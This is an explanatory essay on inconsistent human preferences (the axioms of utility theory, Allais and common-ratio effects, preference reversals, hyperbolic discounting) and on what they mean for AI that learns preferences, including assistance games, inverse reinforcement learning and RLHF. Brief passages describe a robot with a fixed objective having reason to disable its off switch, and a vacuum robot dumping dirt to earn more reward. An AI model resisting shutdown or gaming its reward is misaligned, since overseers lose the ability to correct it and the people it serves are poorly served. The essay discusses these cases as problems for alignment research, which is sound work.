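# Inconsistent human preferences, remembered experience and the objectives of beneficial AI

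## Why an AI that serves people needs a theory of their preferences

A machine built to serve people needs some account of what they prefer. AI researchers took theirs largely from economics, which usually assumes that each person has one consistent ranking of all possible outcomes. People do not behave as if they had such a ranking. Their choices contradict one another, they drop plans when the time comes to carry them out, and they decide whether to repeat an experience based on memories that differ from how it felt at the time. An AI system that learns from human choices or ratings learns from this behavior, and its designers have to decide which of a person's conflicting evaluations it should act on.

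In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes the usual way of building AI as the "standard model", in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A chess program's objective is to win. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, has a reward function that scores each step, and it learns to maximise the expected sum of those scores. Russell doubts that anyone can write down a person's objectives completely in this way. But a machine that maximises needs a quantity to maximise, so the designer of a machine that serves people still has to find some way to turn their preferences into numbers.

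### From preferences to a utility function

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to do it. Write A ≽ B when a person finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B when she strictly prefers A, and A ~ B when she is indifferent. The options can be plain outcomes or lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, and [pA, (1−p)C] is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms for such preferences:

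- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. She can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p, [pA, (1−p)C] ~ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then for any C and any p, [pA, (1−p)C] ≽ [pB, (1−p)C]. Mixing the same third option into both sides does not change which side she prefers.

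The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, a number for each outcome, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The function is unique up to scale and origin. If u fits her preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

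Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. If we give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 instead, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, we can't compare her utilities with another person's without further assumptions.

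The lotteries matter because the results of a machine's actions are seldom certain, so it has to average over possible outcomes. A ranking alone is not enough for this. For example, a gamble with even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while one with even odds of 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. But if the numbers show only rank order, the top outcome could be numbered 10 instead of 5, and then the second gamble has the higher average, 5 against 3.

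People have questioned most of the axioms as requirements of reason, especially completeness, which says that a person can compare any two options. It is not obvious that a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. If an economist defines preference as whatever a person chooses, completeness follows automatically, because the person has to choose something. The same happens when a machine infers preferences from behaviour, and it may record a firm preference where the person had no view.

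The theorem also does not specify what the numbers measure. As Stefánsson points out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, economists claim only that they can represent a person as maximising utility. The numbers need not correspond to anything she feels or recognises.

Reinforcement learning depends on the same conditions. Many researchers assume the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out when this is true. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result, a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can capture a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, which is needed because the reward is given step by step.

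### What goes wrong with a cycle

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells an example from the 1950s in which a university offers a candidate three contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B, because the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay, and B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige, so her preferences form a cycle (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A).

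No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) greater than itself. Whichever of the three contracts a machine picks as her best, there is another she likes more.

The cycle also exposes her to a money pump. She starts with A. The dean offers to swap it for C in return for $20, and she pays. She pays another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. An assistant that carried out each of her pairwise preferences would make all three payments for her.

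Gustafsson grants that someone with cyclic preferences who knows the whole series of offers in advance can turn some of them down, so the simple version of the money-pump argument fails against that person. Gustafsson thinks other versions work even then, and concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational. That may well be right, but it doesn't much help a machine whose user has such preferences anyway.

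### Russell's proposal

Even if a person's preferences were perfectly consistent, someone would still have to state them correctly. King Midas stated his wrongly and got exactly what he asked for. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from an AI textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

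Russell's alternative, set out in *Human Compatible* (2019) and restated in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, has three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from human behaviour, which for Russell includes commands, requests and inaction. These preferences are "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". Each A, B or C in the axioms is now a whole course of future events, and an action is a lottery because nobody knows for certain which course will follow it.

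The uncertainty is meant to make the robot safer. A robot that is sure of its objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once someone turns it off. If it is unsure, it can treat a person's attempt to turn it off as evidence that it was about to do something unwelcome, and in Russell's model it has no incentive to interfere. The proposal also doesn't require the machine to ever finish learning what people want. In October 2026 Russell called perfect alignment of machines with people an unattainable goal, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026).

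Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised the idea as what is now called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and at each step both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). This reward depends on the state of the world s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values, which it revises as it watches the human act. A solution is a pair of strategies that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because both players receive the human's reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it. The model depends on two assumptions, that θ never changes during the game and that the human knows it perfectly. Russell mentions variants that relax the second assumption, but it remains the usual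 starting point, as in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026).

The robot's side of this game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. The inference needs a human model, which is an assumption about how her reward function produces her behaviour. Early methods assumed that she acts optimally. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) adds that the reward function may describe her badly unless her preferences satisfy the axioms.

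An example in Russell's slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, shows how much can depend on the model of the human. A woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. She can make two items while a robot watches, and the robot, which does not know her values, will then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If she were acting alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. The robot would infer from this that she favours staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she instead makes one of each, worth $1.00, the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. She therefore does better by choosing the pair she values slightly less, so her choices in front of the robot are not a plain record of her preferences.

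Developers of chat assistants have mostly used another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare or score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they prefer. The human in RLHF is an outside source of feedback, whereas the human in an assistance game is a second agent in the same environment, as *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes. The paper's assistants, which were trained by playing such games, outperformed assistants trained in other ways, both in simulation and with real people.

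These methods share the assumption that serving a person means satisfying her preferences, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies as one of a cluster of views behind most work on alignment. Wright (2023) disputes this assumption in *Humanity Compatible*, using the example of a patient who knows a treatment would serve her overall good but refuses it because she is afraid of the pain. A preference-satisfying machine might decide she really wants the treatment and manipulate her into having it. Wright, who follows Kant, would have the machine respect her refusal first and then help her with the fear.

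### Two meanings of "utility"

So far, "utility" has had the meaning later economists gave it, a number that summarises choices. For Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, it meant pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, trace how economists kept Bentham's meaning through the nineteenth century and then gradually abandoned it. They did so because they thought that nobody can observe another person's pleasure, and that nobody needs to, since a rational person who wants a pleasant life will choose one, and her choices will already show what pleases her.

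Kahneman and colleagues reject both reasons. They argue that people's reports of pleasure and pain are about as orderly as their reports of loudness or warmth, which psychologists measure routinely. They answer the second reason with the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives an electric shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them. An observer who saw only the patient's choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good.

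The traveller with her three cities illustrates the terms they introduce. Decision utility is the weight that a trip to Cardiff carries in her choice, and an observer infers it from what she chooses. Predicted utility is how good she expects the trip to feel. Momentary utility, which Kahneman and colleagues call "instant utility", is how good or bad each instant of the trip feels. Experienced utility, which they call "total utility", is the sum of momentary utility over the whole trip. Remembered utility is how good she later judges the trip to have been.

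If m(t) is momentary utility at time t and the trip lasts from 0 to T, its experienced utility is

∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt.

Kahneman and colleagues derive this sum from their own axioms. The axioms are that adding neutral time to an episode does not change its value, improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one part with a better part makes the whole better. A minute of a given intensity therefore counts the same wherever it falls in the episode. If the measurements of m(t) record only order, they need rescaling before they can be added. The analysis applies where someone has already judged that how an episode feels is a relevant way to evaluate it, and Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that pleasure is all that matters.

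A traveller who cared only about how her trips felt, and who predicted and remembered those feelings accurately, would rank the three cities the same way on every one of these measures. Ordinary people's rankings differ between measures, partly because memory gives extra weight to the most intense and final moments of an episode. Memory also has a special role in choice because, as Kahneman and colleagues observe, remembered utility is the only kind that people can learn to maximise from personal experience. The same distinctions apply when machines learn people's preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning works from choices, so it recovers decision utility. A rating given afterwards is closer to remembered utility, and neither method measures how the episode felt while it lasted.

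### People who are not like the model

Russell's slides list, under the heading "Real(ish) humans", ways in which actual people differ from the human player in the basic game. People have limited computational power and make mistakes. Russell writes in *If We Succeed* that a machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the loser preferred to lose. People also organise their behaviour into goals and subgoals, and their emotions affect it. They differ from one another, and some are nasty. Russell would give no weight to preferences such as sadism or envy.

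People's preferences also change with experience, which raises the question of whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person she will be in 2035. The machine might also gradually change her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

The remaining entry on the list is "inconsistent, non-additive, memory-laden preferences". If preferences are non-additive, the value of an episode is not the sum of the values of its steps, so a reward function that adds up scores for each step will give the wrong value. If they are memory-laden, what a person wants from the future depends on how she remembers the past. Beneath the entry Russell has written "two selves" and Kahneman's name, referring to Kahneman's distinction between the self that lives through an experience and the self that remembers it and makes the next decision. The basic assistance game uses a single θ for both selves.

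## Choices that break the axioms of utility theory

A single utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they satisfy the axioms. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have offered people pairs of gambles designed to test one axiom at a time, and many people make choices that break them. But some of the famous results depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the gambles, and researchers still disagree about whether breaking an axiom is a mistake.

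### Independence and the Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known test in 1953. It consists of two choices, with prizes in francs. The first is between A and B:

- A: 100 million for certain.
- B: 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

The second is between C and D:

- C: 100 million with probability 0.11, and nothing with probability 0.89.
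- D: 500 million with probability 0.10, and nothing with probability 0.90.

Many people choose A, because they don't want to risk losing a certain fortune. They then choose D, because an 11% chance feels much like a 10% chance and the prize is five times as large. No utility function allows both choices. Write u(100) for the utility of 100 million, and so on. Choosing A over B means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

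Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Choosing D over C means that

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100),

which contradicts the second line. The axiom at fault is independence. A and B share an 89% chance of 100 million, and C and D are the same two gambles with that shared part changed to an 89% chance of nothing. Independence requires that the shared part make no difference to the choice.

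Allais had a second example, now known as the common-ratio effect. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version in which 80% of people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. If u(0) is 0, the first preference requires u(3,000)/u(4,000) to be above 0.8 and the second requires it to be below 0.8.

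The Allais pattern is famous but does not appear reliably in experiments. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) pooled data from 81 experiments and called the pattern "a fragile empirical finding". In 38 of the experiments, people who chose A and D clearly outnumbered those who chose B and C, as Allais expected. In 27 there was no systematic difference, and in 16 the pattern was reversed. The common-ratio effect appears more consistently. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022), the same three economists found the effect in 85 of 143 experimental designs, no effect in 43 and a reversed effect in 15.

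Several features of an experiment can weaken the Allais pattern, including the size of the prizes and whether they are paid. In a Dutch study that Blavatskyy and colleagues include, about half of a representative sample chose inconsistently when the prizes were imaginary millions. With small real prizes, the figure was 26% in the representative sample and 8% among students. Experimenters can't afford to pay out millions, so it is hard to separate the effect of using real money from the effect of offering smaller sums.

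People's choices also depend on how the gambles are described. In a 1989 study by John Conlisk, 44% of people chose A and D in the usual presentation and 7% chose B and C. When Conlisk broke the same gambles into three steps, 11% chose A and D and 17% chose B and C. The probabilities affect choices too. Moving from A to B takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize and adds ten to the top prize and one to the chance of nothing. Experiments that divide the points about evenly tend to produce the reverse pattern. In one of them, 56% of people chose B and C and 3% chose A and D.

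The reversed pattern also violates independence, so these results don't support the axiom. Across the 83 experiments in a manuscript version of the Allais study, the share of people who chose inconsistently ranged from 5% to 74%. *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) reports that humans and monkeys given choices with matching payoffs both violated independence over a broad range of probabilities, so the violations don't depend on people misreading a written question.

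### Transitivity

The job candidate whose cyclic preferences made her a money pump was an invented example. In 1969 Tversky tried to produce such cycles in the laboratory, using five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

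Tversky used five gambles, a to e, and showed each with its prize printed and its chance of winning drawn as a shaded slice of a disc, without a number. The slices for neighbouring gambles looked almost the same, so Tversky expected people to decide by the prize and choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The slices for a and e were obviously different, so Tversky expected people to choose e over a, which would complete a cycle.

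Tversky picked the eight of 18 students who seemed most prone to the pattern, and showed them each pair of gambles 20 times. He needed the repetition because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. He therefore counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it at least half the time. By this standard, most of the eight had cyclic preferences.

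But the choices a person makes most often can form a cycle even if her preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose her ranking of three options fluctuates, and at any moment she is equally likely to have the order x, y, z, the order y, z, x, or the order z, x, y. Over many trials, she will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x two-thirds of the time each.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober proposed a stricter test in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). Write P(x,y) for the proportion of trials on which a person chooses x over y. If she has some transitive ranking on every trial, however much it fluctuates, then for any three options

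P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

The person in the example passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who followed the same cycle 80% of the time would fail, since 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, which is more than 1. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and ran a new experiment. They found most of the data compatible with transitive preferences that fluctuate, and concluded that nobody had yet produced unambiguous evidence of intransitive ones.

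Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) also questioned Tversky's analysis, noting in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that it did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that the early replications supported Tversky but the later ones mostly did not. They model people as comparing gambles one feature at a time, which can produce either transitive or intransitive choices depending on how much weight people give each difference.

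True cycles therefore seem to be much rarer than violations of independence. A machine could still construct a cycle by mistake if it recorded the majority choice for each pair of options and treated the results as one fixed set of preferences.

### Choosing and pricing

Utility theory also assumes that a preference doesn't depend on how someone asks about it. This condition, called invariance, is not one of the four axioms, but without it a person has no single set of preferences for the axioms to describe. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested it in 1971 with pairs of bets of about equal expected value. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest win, and the other a low chance of a large win. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later used this pair:

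- The safer bet: a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot: an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

Lichtenstein and Slovic first asked people to choose one bet from each of several pairs, and later asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many people chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the long shot. Of 173 participants in the first experiment, 127 (73%) did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

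Grether and Plott set out to discredit this result. Their 1979 paper lists 13 possible explanations for it, including poor incentives, confusion and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists. They designed their experiments to rule out as many of these as possible, but the reversals persisted. People who received a fixed payment put a higher price on the long shot in 56% of the cases where they chose the safer bet. Among people who played for real money, the figure was 70%. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, occurred in only a little over a tenth of cases.

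If we take the prices at face value, these people have cyclic preferences. Someone who would sell the long shot for $5 and the safer bet for $3.50 is indifferent between each bet and its price. She prefers $5 to $3.50, so she should prefer the long shot, but she chose the safer bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found in 1990 that only about a tenth of reversals came from intransitive preferences. The most common cause was overpricing of the long shot. One explanation is that a person asked for a price starts from the amount she could win and doesn't adjust it far enough for the low odds.

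What a machine learns about people's preferences can therefore depend on how it asks. It would conclude that people prefer the safer bet if it learned from their choices, but the riskier one if it learned from the prices they put on the bets. Collecting more answers of either kind would only make it more confident in the conclusion it had already reached.

### Prospect theory

Bruhin (2022) points out that the same people often accept risks in some choices and refuse them in others, and that many of them buy state lottery tickets. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, is the main alternative to expected utility for describing how people choose. It is not meant as a standard for how they should choose.

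It changes the expected utility formula in two ways. The first is that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of valuing their final wealth. For a gain or loss of x, the 1992 version uses

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent makes each extra dollar count for a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers for the median participant in their experiment.

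The second change is that people weight outcomes by a distorted version of their probabilities. For gains, the weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

The probability weighting function w overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. For example, w(0.01) is about 0.06 and w(0.99) is about 0.91. An increase from 99% to certainty therefore raises the weight by much more than 0.01.

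This is enough to explain Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio choices. If we set the value of $4,000 at 1, the value of $3,000 is 0.78. An 80% chance gets a weight of 0.61, so an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.61, and people prefer the certain $3,000. But a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.26 and a 25% chance gets 0.29. A 20% chance of $4,000 is therefore worth 0.26 and a 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 0.29 × 0.78 = 0.23, so people now prefer the gamble on $4,000.

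With the same estimates, however, the theory predicts that people will choose B over A in Allais's original problem, when most choose A. The reversed patterns are also a difficulty for the theory. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* notes that they are common in some sets of problems, such as those where the second pair's probabilities are not much smaller than the first's. Blavatskyy and colleagues argue that a good theory should predict when these effects do and don't appear, instead of being built around one canonical example.

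### Do people disown their violations?

A descriptive theory can predict that someone will choose A and D, but a machine that serves her also needs information about whether she would stand by those choices. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had built a theory of rational choice on a version of independence, gave Allais inconsistent answers at a conference in Paris in 1952. On reflection, Savage changed his answers and wrote, "I have corrected an error." Allais did not think the original answers were an error. According to Mongin (2019), Allais meant the example as an argument about what a rational person may choose, and decision theorists did not generally use it as evidence about what people do until the late 1970s.

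*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) addresses this dispute with an experiment on 110 participants, most of them students. Participants first said, for each of several rules, whether they wanted it to make certain choices for them or preferred to make those choices themselves. Six of the rules were axioms, including transitivity and independence, and another six were their opposites. The opposite of transitivity, for example, would pick C over A for someone who had chosen A over B and B over C. People accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

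Next, participants chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it as often as those who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had chosen, and let them change either, both or neither. In 47% of 468 conflicts with the axioms, people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom, and in 13% they gave up the axiom. They left 37% unresolved, possibly in part because they were tired, since this happened more often towards the end.

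The total combines very different results for different axioms. People changed their lottery choices in 66% of conflicts with transitivity, but in only 34% of conflicts with independence. In an online follow-up with 500 people, they changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite equally often. Those changes may therefore show only that some people will follow any rule they have accepted.

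Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data axiom by axiom. They found that people moved towards an axiom more than towards its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and the rule that if you choose an option from three, you should still choose it when one of the other two is removed. Their own experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for this rule, but the effect was much smaller. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite.

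The evidence on independence is less favourable to Savage. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave people who had violated the axiom a written argument for it, and gave those who had obeyed it an argument for Allais's choices. Violation was still the most common pattern afterwards, but the study had only 29 participants and no real payments. In a later version with 147 participants and real payments, 32 of the 60 people who had violated the axiom switched to obeying it, but 33 of the other 87 switched to violating it, so the overall rate of violation stayed at about 41%. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people reject the axiom, but also that it may be too complicated for them to see when they have broken it. If people reject the axiom, a machine should respect their choices, but if they don't understand it, a clearer explanation might change those choices.

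The newest study finds even more deliberate violation. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look better by presenting them next to absurd alternatives. They left out the alternatives and let everyone revise their choices, including people who had not accepted the axiom at first. They also displayed the lotteries so people could see what each would pay in the same circumstances. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional, meaning that the person kept the choice and rejected the axiom. The other 30% were mistakes by the person's own standard.

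Their results on transitivity conflict with the earlier ones, because their participants violated the axiom more often on purpose than by mistake. The choice of lotteries probably explains much of the conflict. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity one option was clearly better than the others, so a violation was probably a mistake. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries in which a person might have a reason to break the axiom. Neither set of lotteries is typical of everyday decisions, so we cannot use either study to estimate what share of ordinary inconsistencies are mistakes.

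### Reasons to break an axiom

One such reason is regret. Herweg and colleagues use this pair, in which each column is something that may happen, with its probability:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but Lottery 1 has a 62% chance of paying something and Lottery 2 only 58%. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less must choose Lottery 1. But in the last column, Lottery 1 pays nothing and Lottery 2 pays €30. Someone who especially dreads missing out on a large prize could choose Lottery 2, knowing what she is giving up. In 1992, Graham Loomes and colleagues offered 90 people a version with smaller prizes, and 42% chose the equivalent of Lottery 2.

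Regret can explain the Allais choices too. A person who gambles on B and gets nothing has thrown away a certain fortune, which may feel worse than getting nothing from D. If r stands for "nothing, with regret", her two choices require only that

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(r).

This is possible whenever u(r) is far enough below u(0). On this description she only appeared to break independence, because the analyst had counted two different outcomes as one. But with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, an analyst can make any behaviour consistent. The axioms then rule nothing out, and a machine cannot use them to predict what she will do next. The machine needs independent evidence that regret matters to her, such as what she says about it or how she chooses in other situations where it could arise.

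Another reason is that she may have no preference to begin with. Suppose she can't compare a job in Cardiff with a job in Bangkok. Adding $500 to the Cardiff salary would improve that job, but might not make it better than the Bangkok job. If she has to choose, she might take the original Cardiff job over Bangkok on one day and Bangkok over the improved Cardiff job on another. Since she also prefers the improved Cardiff job to the original, her choices form a cycle. She has not made an error in reasoning about her preferences, because she had no preference between the Cardiff and Bangkok jobs.

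### Noise and systematic violation

A machine that learns from choices has to allow for some inconsistency, since even someone with a perfectly good utility function will sometimes press the wrong button. The usual way is a probabilistic choice model, in which the better option is more likely but not certain to be chosen. In the most common version, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[EU(A) − EU(B)])).

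The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the option with the higher expected utility. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the better option. With enough data, the model can recover her utility function despite her mistakes.

The model can't explain the Allais pattern. The derivation above shows that EU(A) − EU(B) and EU(C) − EU(D) are the same quantity, 0.11u(100) − 0.10u(500) − 0.01u(0). The model therefore gives the same probability, p, to choosing A in the first problem and C in the second. If her slips are independent, she chooses A and D with probability p(1−p), and B and C with the same probability. The two inconsistent patterns should therefore be equally common, and neither should exceed 25%. This also holds for a group of people with different utility functions, because it holds for each of them. In Conlisk's standard version,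 44% of subjects chose A and D, and 7% chose B and C.

The common-ratio effect is harder to distinguish from noise. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so slips become more likely in the second problem. Under the model, an expected-utility maximiser who makes slips and takes the certain $3,000 90% of the time should take the 25% chance of $3,000 only 63% of the time. Her slips alone would then produce the common-ratio pattern 33% of the time and its reverse 6% of the time. Some researchers have argued for this reason that the evidence for the effect could be noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tested this in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, using new data and a method that does not depend on a particular model of errors. They found systematic preferences behind both effects that noise could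 not explain.

A machine that treats a systematic violation as noise will draw the wrong conclusions. With u(0) set to 0 and u(500) to 1, a machine given only choices of A over B will infer that u(100) is above 10/11, and one given only choices of D over C will infer that it is below 10/11. If the machine is given both equally often, the best-fitting value is 10/11, and it will conclude that she is indifferent in both problems and chooses at random, when in fact she has a firm preference in each.

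## Preferences that reverse as time passes

A person can break the axioms with two choices made a minute apart, but she can also contradict herself over time, by making a plan and dropping it when the day comes, although she has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency. It is a problem for a machine that serves her, because her plan and her later choice are both evidence of what she wants, and they call for different actions. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning cannot represent such reversals, because it discounts future rewards exponentially, the one form of discounting that never produces them.

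### Three ways to discount the future

Most people prefer a good thing sooner to the same thing later. Economists describe this with a discount function d(t), the weight a person gives today to a reward that will arrive after a delay of t, with d(0) = 1. If she expects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, their value to her today is

r₀ + d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + …

The oldest of the common versions is exponential discounting, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937:

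d(t) = γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1.

Exponential discounting reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion for each extra day of delay. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its immediate value tomorrow and 0.81 the day after. Reinforcement learning uses the same formula, partly because it keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite.

Hyperbolic discounting uses a different curve:

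d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k above 0.

The weight given to a future reward falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly as the delay grows. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites a large body of evidence that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in this way. The paper gives the example of a stranger who offers someone $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now. If the stranger offered $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day.

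Suppose k is 0.2 per day. The $1.1 million tomorrow is then worth 1.1/1.2 million today, or about $917,000, which is less than the $1 million available today. In the second choice, the earlier payment is worth 1/74 of a million, about $13,500, and the later one is worth 1.1/74.2 of a million, about $14,800. This value of k therefore fits both choices, but no value of γ does, because γ would have to be below 1/1.1 for the first choice and above it for the second.

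Economists often prefer a simpler approximation, called quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting:

d(0) = 1, and d(t) = βδᵗ for every later t.

Here δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor, and β is a further discount factor that applies equally to everything in the future. If β is below 1, the person has a present bias. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) shows how this can reverse a choice. A "virtue" yields 25 units of utility in the first period and 200 in the second, while a "vice" yields 100 in each. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. If both are available immediately, the virtue is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the vice is worth 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so the person takes the vice. If both are one period away, β applies to all of the utility. The virtue is then worth 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and the vice 0.5 × 200 = 100, so the person plans to take the virtue.

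### Why only exponential discounting keeps a plan stable

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such a reversal. The core of the argument needs only two rewards. Suppose a person can have x after a delay of t days, or a larger reward y one day later. She prefers to wait if d(t+1)y is greater than d(t)x, which is the same as

d(t+1)/d(t) > x/y.

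As the days pass, t shrinks while x and y stay the same. She will keep to her plan for every pair of rewards only if the ratio on the left is the same at every delay. If it differed between two delays, we could choose x and y so that x/y fell between the two values, and she would change her mind between those delays. If we call this constant ratio γ, then d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ², and so on, which is exponential discounting.

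Conversely, an exponential discounter's preferences do not reverse as time passes. When n days pass, the discounter divides the weight of everything still to come by γⁿ. This divides the value of every option by the same number, so it cannot change which option is best.

With hyperbolic discounting, the ratio of one day's weight to the previous day's is (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t+1)), which rises towards 1 as the delay of t days grows. If k is 0.2, the ratio is 0.83 between today and tomorrow and 0.997 between consecutive days a year from now. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the ratio is βδ between today and tomorrow and δ between any later pair of consecutive days, so the person changes her mind only when some of the consequences become immediate.

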